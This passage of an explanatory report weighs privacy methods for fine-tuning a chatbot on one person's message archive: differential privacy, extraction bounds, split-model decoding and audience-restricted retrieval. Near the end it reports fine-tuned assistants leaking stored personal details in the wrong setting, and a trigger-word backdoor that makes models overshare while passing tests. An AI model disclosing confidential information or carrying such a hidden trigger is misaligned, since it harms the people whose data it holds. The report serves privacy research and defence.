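2. Clip each example's gradient g to a maximum length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random number to the total for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
4. Divide by B and update the weights with the result.

The update therefore uses

(1/B) · (Σ g · min(1, C/‖g‖) + noise), with noise ~ N(0, σ²C²) for each weight.

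After clipping, no single example can move the sum by more than C, and the added noise hides a difference of that size. The strength of the noise relative to C is the *noise multiplier*, σ. An accounting program calculates ε from σ, δ, the number of updates and the batch sampling method. Maya's earlier settings included clipping without noise, which has no finite ε because nothing hides the clipped difference.

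### Choosing what to protect

When records come from many people, a guarantee can cover everything that one person contributed. If the guarantee covered everything Maya contributed to her archive, D would be the whole archive and D′ would be empty. The definition would then require a model trained on everything she ever wrote to look much like a model trained on nothing, so the model could learn almost none of her style. Because the model is meant to imitate her, Maya has to choose a smaller unit of protection.

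| Unit of protection | What differs between D and D′ | Units in the archive | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | A single message | Perhaps 70,000 | Anything that more than one message reveals |
| One conversation | One conversation | 12,000 | Anything that comes up in several conversations |
| One contact | Every conversation with that person | 40 | What Maya and others say about that person elsewhere |
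| The owner | Everything | 1 | Very little, but the model is useless |

The software calculates ε for one training example, regardless of which of these units Maya wants to protect, so the way she builds her examples determines what the guarantee covers. If she makes one example per reply and includes the conversation so far as input, Ruben's message with the code is part of the input for every later reply. With six such replies, a guarantee for one example covers only a sixth of the code's appearances. If she instead makes each conversation a single example, the guarantee covers the whole conversation.

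Protecting a contact also requires deciding which messages belong to whom. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) give the example of an email in which Alice wishes Bob a good recovery from surgery. If each email belongs only to its sender, the guarantee protects Alice, but the model may still learn about Bob's surgery. They instead assign each email to its sender and all its recipients, and call two datasets neighbours if they differ only in the text of any or all of the emails involving one person. They then train on a subset chosen so that nobody is involved in more than a fixed number of emails. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard, but a simple greedy selection was competitive with more elaborate methods in most of their tests.

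Maya would have to leave herself out of this scheme, because she takes part in every conversation and a limit of ten per person would leave her with only ten. The scheme also wouldn't protect her sister, whose number appears in conversations with other people. To protect her sister, Maya would have to assign each conversation to everyone it mentions, which takes the same search as deleting her sister's number. Even then, the guarantee covers only what people wrote. It treats who wrote to whom as public, so it doesn't hide that Ruben is in the archive.

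### What epsilon 5 means for Maya's secrets

An ε doesn't state how likely a leak is. It limits how much the model can improve somebody's guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove this for attackers who may prompt a model as often as they like and then submit a short list of guesses. Let κ be the chance that the best list contains the secret when the attacker knows everything except what the protected example adds. With the example in the training data, the chance of success is at most

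e^ε · κ + δ, or 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − κ) if that is smaller.

If a phone number appears in one conversation, an attacker might have a 1 in 10 million chance of guessing it without the model. Differential privacy with ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001 gives a strong guarantee, limiting the attacker's chance with the model to 148 × 0.0000001 + 0.00001, or about 0.000025 (1 in 40,000).

It disappears when the detail repeats. If one secret appears in k examples, the pair (ε, δ) becomes

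(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)).

For the ten conversations that contain the sister's number, taken together, ε rises to 50 and e^50 is about 5 × 10^21. The new δ is far above 1, so the guarantee sets no limit on what the model can reveal from them. The guarantee for each conversation still holds, but it only compares the model with one trained without that conversation, which would still have learned the number from the other nine.

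The guarantee is also weak for secrets that are easy to guess. Suppose someone who knows Ruben is ill could guess his disease correctly 5 percent of the time by naming the most likely one. Multiplying by 148 gives more than 100 percent, so the limit comes from the other formula, 1 − 0.0067 × 0.95, which is about 99 percent. Even if the diagnosis came up in only one conversation, ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001 wouldn't rule out a model that almost always reveals it.

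This is partly because ε and δ give only a crude summary of what Gaussian noise does. If every update uses all the data, the whole run is equivalent to comparing two bell curves whose centres are μ = √T/σ apart, where T is the number of updates. Che and colleagues give the matching limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. For a run that just meets ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, μ is about 1.12. A 5 percent guess corresponds to −1.64 on the curve, and adding μ gives about −0.53, which converts back to 30 percent. For k conversations, the shift is k times as large.

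| Secret | Conversations | Best guess without them | Limit from ε and δ | Limit from the noise itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phone number mentioned once | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 44,000 |
| The door code | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Ruben's diagnosis, had it come up once | 1 | 5% | 99% | 30% |
| Ruben's diagnosis | 3 | 5% | None | 96% |
| The sister's number | 10 | 1 in 10 million | None | None |

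Maya should therefore record the noise multiplier and the number of updates as well as the ε that the software prints. The door code is well protected either way, although an attacker who can try ten codes at the door starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance, which raises the two limits to 15 and 2.4 percent. A diagnosis mentioned once could still become six times as easy to guess, which might be informative to someone already wondering about Ruben.

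### Why a small archive needs more noise

Each update gets the same amount of noise whether the batch contains ten examples or ten thousand. The update is then divided by the batch size, which shrinks the noise, so privacy reduces the model's accuracy less as the data grow. We can calculate the size of this effect for Maya's model.

Suppose she trains a rank-4 adapter on the query and value tables of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 1.3 million weights. She makes 30 updates, each using every example. To reach ε = 5 at δ = 0.00001, she needs σ = √30/1.12, or about 4.9. A widely used but looser accounting method, based on Rényi divergence, gives about 5.8, so a program that uses it adds nearly a fifth more noise than necessary. The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 4.9C, so the noise vector for all 1.3 million weights has a length of about 4.9C × √1,300,000, or 5,600C. Dividing that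 length by the number of examples gives the noise in one averaged update, which compares with the clipping limit C as follows.

| Number of units | Noise in one update, as a multiple of C | Noise over all 30 updates, relative to the largest possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 examples | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 12,000 conversations | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 500 conversations | 11 | 2 |
| 40 contacts | 140 | 26 |
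| 1 owner | 5,600 | 1,000 |

The last column is smaller because the random noise added to each update partly cancels. After 30 updates, the combined noise is only √30, or about 5.5, times as long as the noise in one update. If the updates themselves all point the same way, their sum is 30 times as long as one update. The noise therefore shrinks by a factor of about 5.5 relative to the signal.

Maya can't improve this ratio by training for longer. Doubling the number of updates requires √2 times the noise to keep ε at 5, which cancels the benefit of the extra averaging. Regardless of the number of updates, the ratio is √d/(μN), where d is the number of weights and N the number of units. She can improve it only by using more units, training fewer weights or accepting a weaker guarantee.

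Keeping only a few conversations from each contact does not help either. With ten from each, she would train on 400 conversations, but protecting a contact would mean hiding ten clipped gradients at once, which takes ten times the noise. The ratio of noise to training examples would be the same as with 40 units.

The noise spreads over 1.3 million directions, so with 500 conversations its component along any one useful direction is only about 0.01C per update. A ratio of 2 therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of what the model learns is nonsense. The noise does damage by disturbing all the weights slightly at the same time. However, the "largest possible signal" overstates the real signal, because it assumes that every reply pushes the weights in the same direction. The figures are useful for comparing archives of different sizes, but not for predicting how much a model will sound like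 Maya.

The formula also gives less noise for smaller adapters. Going from rank 4 to rank 1 cuts the number of weights to a quarter and the noise to half. Chest X-ray experiments in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) are consistent with this, as LoRA beat private training of all weights in 11 of 12 comparisons. In a text-sorting task, *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) found that higher ranks can lower accuracy, especially under strict privacy. A low rank thus reduces both memorization and the accuracy lost to noise.

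Large batches take time, though, because thirty updates over all 12,000 conversations require 360,000 separate gradients, thirty times as many as the single pass recommended earlier. Maya could use small random batches, and the uncertainty about which conversations each batch contains would lower the calculated privacy loss. But *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that the usefulness of DP-SGD for language models depends on very large batches.

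### What private fine-tuning costs in practice

Noor and colleagues also ran their repetition experiment with DP-SGD, at an example-level ε of 5. They made 9,600 extraction attempts, one for each secret on each of four models, each trained three times. None succeeded, even for secrets with fifty copies. Randomly sampling ten replies per secret also revealed none of them.

However, the models did much worse at their ordinary tasks. The table compares training with clipping alone to training with clipping and noise, so the difference comes from the noise.

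| Model | Sorting news items | Checking sentence pairs | Listing personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90.6 → 77.8% | 80.7 → 47.4% | 99.0 → 78.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.6 → 83.3% | 86.3 → 73.8% | 99.5 → 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.7 → 74.7% | 78.3 → 58.0% | 97.5 → 74.5 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 89.1 → 47.8% | 63.9 → 32.4% | 97.3 → 63.4 |

The sentence-pair task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Part of the loss came from the cautious training settings. When Noor and colleagues chose settings for each model by its validation scores, Gemma-2 reached 79 percent on the sentence pairs with ε = 5, against 87 percent without privacy, and Gemma-3 reached 72 percent against 81. LLaMA stayed at 47 percent. Changing ε from 3 to 8 moved accuracy on the news items and sentence pairs by at most about two points, and the models revealed no secrets at any of the three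 levels tested. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) similarly found that Llama-2 was noticeably worse even at ε = 10, and that a much smaller ε made it worse still without adding much protection against membership attacks.

Each of these guarantees protects only a single example. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, protected everything one person had written. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model with LoRA on 240,173 Enron emails, with each sender as the unit of privacy. Senders had written 13 emails on average, with a median of 2, and one had written 5,049. They compared two methods. One keeps at most k emails per sender and adds enough noise to hide k examples at once. The other averages the gradients of a sender's emails, clips the average, and adds noise as if each sender were a single example.

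The two methods gave almost the same result. Chua and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The better method reached 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1, compared with about 19 for training without noise.

That experiment had some 18,000 senders, whereas Maya has 40 contacts. Chua and colleagues' other dataset is a closer comparison. It has 9,600 summaries of only about 180 books, an average of 52 each, and they protected one book at a time. Perplexity was 27.0 at ε = 8 and 27.4 at ε = 0.5, against 24.1 without noise. A sixteenfold change in ε made almost no difference, which probably means that the private models had learned very little at any setting, and Maya should expect worse results with so few contacts.

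Work on images gives a better idea of how private training performs on small datasets. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) trained image classifiers on a benchmark with 1,000 training pictures per task. On a task with 100 categories, or about ten pictures each, accuracy fell from 72 percent without privacy to 39 percent at ε = 8 and 3 percent at ε = 1. On satellite photographs in ten categories, it fell only from 95 to 92 percent at ε = 8. Private training seems to keep patterns that many examples share and lose those that only a few examples teach. That could suit Maya, whose general tone appears in thousands of replies, but the model might not learn the particular way she talks to her oldest friend.

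*LLM-CEG* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 300 short sentences from patient records. Its perplexity on general text (lower is better) was about 180 after ordinary training and about 120 after private training. The ordinary model had overfitted to the 300 sentences and partly lost its command of other English. A model that had learned nothing from the records would also have kept its general English, so this result doesn't show that private training taught the model its task. Nobody seems to have tested whether acquaintances would recognize a person in a model privately trained to imitate them.

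### When tests find no leak and the bound is empty

In the repetition experiment, fifty copies of a secret raise ε from 5 to 250. The guarantee is then too weak to rule out a model that recites the secret every time, but no model recited it even once. Che and colleagues saw the same gap between the guarantee and actual leakage when they fine-tuned a 410-million-weight model with differential privacy, using ε between 0.05 and 16 and up to eight copies of each planted secret. They found no measurable memorization and no successful extraction in any of 28 combinations of settings. Without noise, eight copies raised the model's average score on the secret by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

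Che and colleagues warn against reading this as a successful test of the theory. Above ε = 4, the theoretical limit on the rise in the same score is at least 0.96, so measuring zero can't contradict the theory. Only eight of the combinations had a limit low enough that a violation would have shown up.

Stopping known attacks can take far less noise than any meaningful guarantee requires. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with noise multipliers around 0.01, hundreds of times smaller than Maya's 4.9. Even a little noise greatly reduced the share of training passages that a model completed word for word, with minimal effect on its quality. At the higher noise levels, the text that models still completed word for word was mostly predictable, such as "6789" after "12345".

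People who accept a large ε argue that the formula describes an attacker who doesn't exist, because it has to hold for every possible dataset and for someone who knows every record but one. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) shows that one simple private procedure with ε = 7.5 gives no meaningful protection against a worst-case attacker. A more realistic attacker, however, can correctly guess whether a record was in the data at most 52.5 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin toss. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) tested attackers on models trained to read handwritten digits. It found much more leakage when the attacker could tamper with the training gradients and watch every update than when the attacker saw only the finished model's predictions. According to the paper, practitioners often rely on this gap when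 they choose weak guarantees to get better models.

Sceptics point out that a failed attack is evidence about that attack only. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested models trained at several values of ε with an attack that reads the weights, and concluded that nobody can take the benefits of a large ε for granted. Noor and colleagues make a similar reservation about their own zero: stronger prompts or more samples might recover something. (Researchers can also turn an attack's success into a lower estimate of ε, but an attack that finds nothing doesn't yield an upper one.)

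For Maya, the disagreement matters most if she gives away the adapter file. A published file has to withstand attacks that people will invent later, and only a formal limit covers those. If she runs a bot instead, she can switch it off when a better attack appears, so today's test results are a reasonable basis for a decision. The realistic-attacker argument is also weaker for her than for a hospital, because it assumes the attacker knows little about the other records, and a close friend may know much of what is in her archive.

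### Guarantees against extraction only

Differential privacy hides even whether a conversation was in the archive. Maya might accept a weaker guarantee, that the model can't reveal what the conversation said. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues define such a guarantee for a list of secrets. For each secret, the trainer states an attacker's chance of guessing it before seeing the model and sets a limit on the attacker's chance of reconstructing it from the model. Valuable secrets can get stricter limits than trivial ones.

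Their method is DP-SGD with one addition that suits repetitive archives. Before training, a program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how often the example enters a batch. The weights of all examples that contain the same secret can't add up to more than a set limit, and the program keeps as much data as possible within that limit. If the limit for the sister's number were 1, her ten conversations would together count as much as one ordinary conversation. In a test on abstracts of scientific papers, with 100,000 uncommon words standing in for secrets, the weighting cut the noise required to about an eighth and lowered the loss on new text by about 7.5 percent.

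Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues justify the weaker guarantee by assuming that the trainer owns the secrets, as a trading company owns its code. Maya is the trainer, but the diagnosis belongs to Ruben, who gains nothing if her model sounds more natural. Ganesh and colleagues also say that identifying the secrets, and the examples that contain them, is perhaps the hardest part of using the method. If Maya could identify them, she could edit the ten conversations instead.

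*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) describes a method that splits the training data in half, fine-tunes one model on each half, and combines the two models to answer each question. It needs neither a list nor any noise. TRAP also compares two halves, but it does so during training, while this method compares them at every token of the answer. If a secret appears in only one half, the model fine-tuned on the other half keeps it out of the answer.

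For example, two models might predict a digit of a door code. One has memorized the digit and gives it a probability of 0.91, leaving 0.01 for each of the other nine. The other has not memorized it and gives every digit 0.10. A simple way to combine the models is to take the lower of the two probabilities for each digit and rescale the results to sum to 1. This gives the memorized digit 0.53, which is still a serious leak, because the first model's low probabilities for the other nine digits carry over to the combined model.

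Segal and colleagues avoid this by dividing each model's probabilities by their geometric mean over all possible tokens. In the example, the memorized digit scores 58 in the first model and 1 in the second, while the other digits score 0.64 and 1, respectively. Taking the lower score for each digit gives 1 for the memorized digit and 0.64 for each of the others. After rescaling, the memorized digit has a probability of 0.15, not far above the 0.10 expected by chance. They also keep only the ten tokens on which each fine-tuned model departs most from the base model, and reset all others to the base model's values.

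The method was tested on invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers. Each half of the data had 3,000 examples, and training made fifty passes over them to encourage memorization. An attacker who typed a name got the complete ID 73 percent of the time from a single model, 15 percent from the simple combination, and less than 0.1 percent from the method's combined model. On ordinary text, the combined models predicted the next token about as well as a single fine-tuned model, or slightly better.

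The protection was weaker for ordinary prose. Given the opening of a mathematical abstract from the training data, the attacker recovered the next token 84 percent of the time from a single model and 46 percent from the combined one. For abstracts outside the training data, the rate was 38 percent. A sentence such as "Ruben has cancer" is more like the abstracts than the ID numbers.

The formal limit is on how much more probable the combined model can make a token than a similar model trained without the secret. How well this prevents extraction depends on whether comparing those two probabilities is the best an attacker can do. The limit also requires each secret to be in only one half of the data, but a random split almost always puts the sister's number in both. Segal and colleagues suggest placing similar examples in the same half, which Maya could do for conversations she knows about.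 The method protects the secret only from people who can query just the combined model. Anyone who obtains the two adapters can query each one separately, including the one that has memorized the secret. Each answer also requires running the base model and both fine-tuned models.

### Which guarantee suits which release

If Maya only wants a bot for her forty contacts, the split-model method is the more promising choice, because contacts see only its answers and it lowers quality only a little. She would have to keep both adapters on her own computer. No result shows how well the method works on a personal archive, and each adapter would be trained on only 6,000 of her conversations.

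If she wants to publish the adapter, she needs a guarantee that still applies once other people have the file. Differential privacy and the method of Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues both provide one, but only differential privacy works without a list of secrets. She should treat each conversation as one example, use the whole archive for every update and keep the rank at 4 or below. She should also remove repeated details before training, since each extra copy of a detail raises the ε that applies to it. Cleaning and noise complement each other because she is likely to remember and search for a detail that came up in ten conversations, while noise best protects details that came up once and that she has forgotten.

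Strictly, she should also count every trial run toward the privacy loss. If she trains five versions on the archive and publishes the one that sounds most like her, her choice depends on the private data too. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues note that researchers and practitioners commonly ignore this loss. She can avoid most of it by testing the settings on the messages of a friend who has agreed to it, then training once on her own. Even a careful run limits what the model can reveal about Ruben's illness only if she first deletes two of the three conversations that mention it. If she can find two, she can probably find and delete the third.

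## Keeping private facts in a searchable store instead of the model

Maya could keep private facts in a database on her computer and have software look them up when they are relevant to a conversation. She would then fine-tune for style only, or use a general model without fine-tuning. Cleaning and noise, by contrast, are meant to keep private facts out of the weights while the model learns from messages that contain them.

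The usual technique is *retrieval-augmented generation*. A program cuts the archive into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts an incoming message the same way, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the model's prompt. Guo and colleagues pasted in up to five passages. A *memory system* stores notes that a language model has written about the conversations. In Shi and colleagues' version, the bottom layer holds notes on single conversations, the middle layer combines related events, and the top layer lists general themes.

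People can search a store of their private data, correct it and delete a record with certainty, none of which they can do with a model's weights. They can also give different people access to different records. But someone who steals the store gets every message in it word for word.

### One question to the bot

Suppose a colleague of Ruben's, who is also one of Maya's contacts, asks the bot on Telegram how Ruben is doing.

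1. Telegram delivers the message with the sender's account and the chat it belongs to.
2. The bot's software works out who will be able to read the reply.
3. The software searches the store. The closest matches are Ruben's message that the lump was lymphoma and Maya's message to her sister that he has cancer.
4. The software builds a prompt from its instructions, the recent chat and the matches.
5. The model writes a reply.
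6. A filter checks the reply, and the software sends it.

An ordinary search ranks passages by relevance and ignores who is asking, so both messages would go into the prompt. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule that acts between the search and the prompt. The software labels each stored item with its audience, the people who were in the conversation it came from. An item F may enter the prompt for a conversation C only if

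V(C) ⊆ Aud(F),

where V(C) is everyone who can read the reply and Aud(F) is the item's audience. In other words, everybody reading must have been there the first time. If the software can't tell who is reading, it assumes that anyone might be and admits only items marked as public.

The table applies the rule to four of Maya's messages.

| Who can read the reply | Ruben's message about lymphoma | Maya's message to her sister about Ruben | The door code from Ruben | The sister's number, as Maya sent it to a cousin |
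|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maya's sister | No | Yes | No | No |
| The cousin | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ruben's colleague | No | No | No | No |
| Ruben and his colleague, in a group | No | No | No | No |

The rule also blocks some harmless replies. A second cousin who asks for the sister's number won't get it, even if the sister would be happy for Maya to share it. The bot also can't tell mutual friends how Ruben is, even if he wants it to. Liu accepts this limitation because letting software infer which facts are common knowledge would bring back the risk of leaks. Maya could widen an item's audience by hand after asking the person concerned.

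If she asks the model to draft a reply to Ruben's colleague, the rule admits everything because she is the only person in that chat. When the model drafts a message, the software should count the recipient as a reader.

Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios, including prying questions and conflicting information about who was present, and no forbidden fact entered a prompt. Since the rule is a fixed comparison of two lists of people, the result mainly shows that the software applied it correctly. The rule also depends on the messaging app identifying the participants correctly.

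### Where access rules can't act

The filter in step 6 comes too late because the model has already used the fact to write its reply. A filter that searches for "cancer" would let through a reply saying that Ruben is tired after his treatment. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) that a fact in a model's prompt can leave traces in its answers even if the model never states it.

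Summaries cause a different problem. A note called "Ruben's difficult year" might combine what he told Maya, what her sister heard and what the quiz team knows, so no single group of contacts should see all of it. Liu withholds such summaries from everyone but the owner. The upper layers of Shi and colleagues' memory system would also have to be withheld, and contacts would then lose much of that system's advantage over a plain search.

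*Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that when a model chooses its own searches, nobody knows beforehand which documents it will access. The software therefore can't check them in advance, so the search function has to run the audience check on every search.

Access rules on the store also don't affect the model's weights. If Maya fine-tunes on the ten replies that contain her sister's number, the model may output the number even when the rules block its retrieval from the store. Moving facts into the store protects people only if she also removes those facts from the training data. The store lets her remove details aggressively without losing them.

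A language model can judge each retrieved item in place of a fixed rule. *HEAMS* (2026), which compares memory systems for AI agents, tested a check that passes on sensitive information only when the task clearly needs it. With the check, the share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.9 to 46.0 percent. An agent with no memory reached 33.2 percent, so by this measure the memory system without the check was slightly worse than no memory.

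*AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents protect explicit identifiers such as credit card numbers far better than personal preferences and similar details. This suggests that a model is more likely to withhold the sister's number than a remark that Ruben has been avoiding the pub, though Maya seems to need its judgment more for remarks like that one.

### How much a store adds to the likeness

Guo and colleagues compared fine-tuning, retrieval, a memory system and combinations of them on 30 everyday questions and 30 about opinions. The volunteer's acquaintances ranked the answers by how likely the volunteer was to have given them. Fine-tuning with retrieval beat retrieval alone in 69 percent of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61 percent. Fine-tuning alone also beat retrieval alone in 61 percent. Fine-tuning combined with the memory system gave the best imitation.

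Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and informal phrasing matter, and the searchable stores helped more with opinions. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short answer in the right tone but named only genres. The ordinary model with retrieval mentioned *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. The fine-tuned model with retrieval gave a short answer that named *Interstellar*.

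Longer histories also made the best combination's answers more similar to the real ones, but only up to about eight years. Maya could therefore leave out her oldest messages, and whatever people confided in them, with little loss of similarity.

Shi and colleagues measured a smaller benefit from memory. Their judges also rated how human each partner seemed on a 1-to-7 scale, separately for general topics and topics that required personal knowledge.

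| Model | Memory | Judged human | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | Layered | 5% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| o1, prompted | Layered | 13% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | Layered | 25% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama, 500 examples | Layered | 25% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama, about 4,000 examples | Layered | 35% | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, full data | None | 42% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
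| Llama, full data | Simple search | 41% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama, full data | Layered | 44% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The real person | | 71% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The three full-data results are too close to rank, since their standard errors are between five and seven points. Memory seems to have helped on personal topics and hurt slightly on general ones. Shi and colleagues noticed that models, particularly the smaller ones, sometimes inserted remembered details into conversations where they didn't fit. They didn't test a prompted model without memory, so we can't tell from the table how much memory added to the prompted model's results.

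In both studies, the adapters in the combined systems were trained on the same messages that filled the store. No one has tested the version that would protect Maya's contacts, in which the adapter is trained on replies stripped of private facts and the store supplies those facts. The results suggest this could work, because the adapter mostly contributed tone.

### Ten years of messages without fine-tuning

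Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an imitation of one of the paper's authors using retrieval alone. The system drew on an archive of 434,085 messages that the author had exchanged with 2,949 people on six platforms. For every reply, it gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since retired, about 25,000 tokens of old messages, along with a description of the author's style, personality test results and a 2,400-word autobiography. They tested the imitation with the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with two partners at once, knows that one is a particular friend, and has to decide which.

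When the system and one of the author's friends both imitated him, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system competed against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time, so the results don't show that the system beats a friend or loses to the author. All 20 participants were male friends of the author. Several thought the system exaggerated his style, for example by using too many emojis.

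To protect the contacts, the author removed sensitive conversations by hand, replaced every name with a code and deleted the key linking codes to names. A researcher watched each game, ready to stop it if the system revealed anything about a third party, but it never did. This is weak evidence of safety, because the players were discussing assigned problems such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof.

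Those topics also hid the drawback of removing names. Wellyanto and colleagues say that it can limit how much useful information the system can recall, but they didn't compare it with a version that kept the names. In a bot for Maya's friends, the problem would be obvious. If she replaced every "Ruben" with a code and deleted the key, the bot couldn't connect a question about Ruben to anything in the store. If she kept the key so the bot could make that connection, the codes would no longer protect him from whoever chats with it. With the audience rule, she can keep the real names and still withhold the messages.

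The project also showed how a store can expose contacts to a company. The original messages never left the author's device, but the versions with codes went to Google's servers for indexing, and passages were sent there again with every reply. Other people had written 61 percent of the messages. Guo and colleagues ran retrieval with a model small enough for a home computer, so Maya doesn't have to accept this exposure.

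Early versions that could search only the author's family chats were polite and reserved, while a version restricted to his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. This favours the audience rule, because a bot that retrieves only what Maya and the person asking have both seen would pick up the tone she uses with that person. However, it would have little to draw on for a contact who rarely writes.

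### Fine-tuning can weaken a model's judgment about privacy

If Maya lets the model decide what to share from the store, fine-tuning it for style may make those decisions worse. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmless-looking data became much more likely to share stored information in the wrong setting.

The main experiment used 3,000 generated requests to an office assistant, each with two helpful answers. In one answer, the assistant used whatever it could find in the user's emails, files and logs without asking, and in the other it asked first. For example, when a user wanted a reminder of their last appointment, both assistants gave the doctor's name and the time. The one that didn't ask also said it had noted the user's back pain and found some articles, though it shared nothing with anyone else.

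Goel and colleagues fine-tuned six models (five from OpenAI and the open-weight Llama-3-8B) on each version, then tested them on 493 unrelated scenarios from the PrivacyLens benchmark. In each scenario, an assistant had come across something sensitive while using tools such as email or a notes app. In one, a banker asked for savings tips for his son's school project, and the notes contained a customer's balance. The model had to answer yes or no to whether it was acceptable to include the information in a message. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

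| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training to ask first | After training to use information freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 91% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 82% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 79% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 66% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 62% | 25% |

A model that scores 2 percent on these questions is answering yes almost every time. It may have learned a general habit of agreeing to use information, which isn't quite the same as losing its understanding of privacy. Goel and colleagues report that the careful training data also reduced accuracy, by less than 1.5 percent, but in their own figures three of the six models lost 14 to 17 percent of their accuracy.

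A second test used CIMemories, a benchmark in which models write messages on behalf of invented people, each with more than a hundred stored facts. Another model judged whether the messages revealed anything inappropriate. The models trained to use information freely lost 15 percent of their accuracy on average, far less than on the yes-or-no questions. One such model, asked to write to a team leader about changing projects, mentioned the user's licensing trouble, which the original model had left out. About three-quarters of GPT-4.1's leaks involved stored details that the task didn't need, mostly home addresses. The rest gave a suitable recipient too much medical or legal detail.

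Maya's messages are more like the other datasets in the study, which are mostly real conversations. Goel and colleagues trained two models on 3,000 examples from each of these datasets and repeated the yes-or-no test. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model lost.

| Training data | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | 20% | 24% |
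| The same, with invented demographic details about the user | 22% | 33% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | 24% | 29% |
| Customer support chats | 19% | 17% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 19% | 20% |

GPT-4o mini's score on the privacy test fell from 84 to about 64 percent after fine-tuning on emotional conversations. Fine-tuning on school maths problems lowered it by only 1.7 percent, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause. Scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2 percent after training on the emotional and support data, and general knowledge was largely unaffected, so Maya wouldn't notice the damage in ordinary quality checks. Goel and colleagues also trained models to overshare only when a trigger word appeared, and these models passed the privacy test when the trigger was absent. The supplier of a tampered base model could use the same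 method.

No dataset in the study was one person's archive. The closest match is probably the emotional conversations. Goel and colleagues found that the examples that pushed a model furthest from protecting privacy were those in which people described their feelings over several turns and got sympathetic replies. Dry, practical exchanges had the opposite effect. Removing the worst tenth of the emotional examples reduced the loss of privacy protection from 24 to 15 percent in one model and from 20 to 11 percent in the other. For Maya, that filter would remove many of the conversations in which friends confide in her. This would protect their secrets but make the model less like her at her kindest. Mixing in examples of an assistant that asks first helped less. When they made up half of the office data, the loss in GPT-4o mini fell only from 98 to 65 percent.

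Unlike fine-tuning, putting up to 256 examples of overeager help in the prompt caused no significant loss on either test. If Maya wants the model to judge what is appropriate, a general model without fine-tuning is therefore the safer choice. If she wants the likeness that fine-tuning brings, software should enforce the audience rule before the model sees anything. The fine-tuned model could still raise something at a bad moment, such as Ruben's illness in a chat with her sister about dinner, but only with someone who already knew.

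### Keeping only a little of each person in the weights

Some researchers shrink the personal part of a model instead of moving the facts out. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, train a shared bank of 32 small components on many users' data. A new user's history determines which components the model uses, and training adjusts eight numbers for that user, compared with 4.19 million in the private adapter they tested. Their method scored better than private adapters and seven other approaches on all 12 measures, which covered sorting items, predicting ratings and writing short texts. Nobody has tested whether this method can make a model chat like a particular person.

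Sui and colleagues didn't measure leakage. The code's eight numbers hold 128 bits at 16 bits each, far too few for an archive. A ten-digit phone number needs only about 33 bits, so the code has room for a single secret, though the training does little to encourage storing one there. The rest of the system may hold more, since the shared bank was trained on other people's histories and the model needs a numerical summary of the user's own history whenever it answers. Sui and colleagues write in their ethics statement that histories, codes and shared components all still need privacy safeguards.

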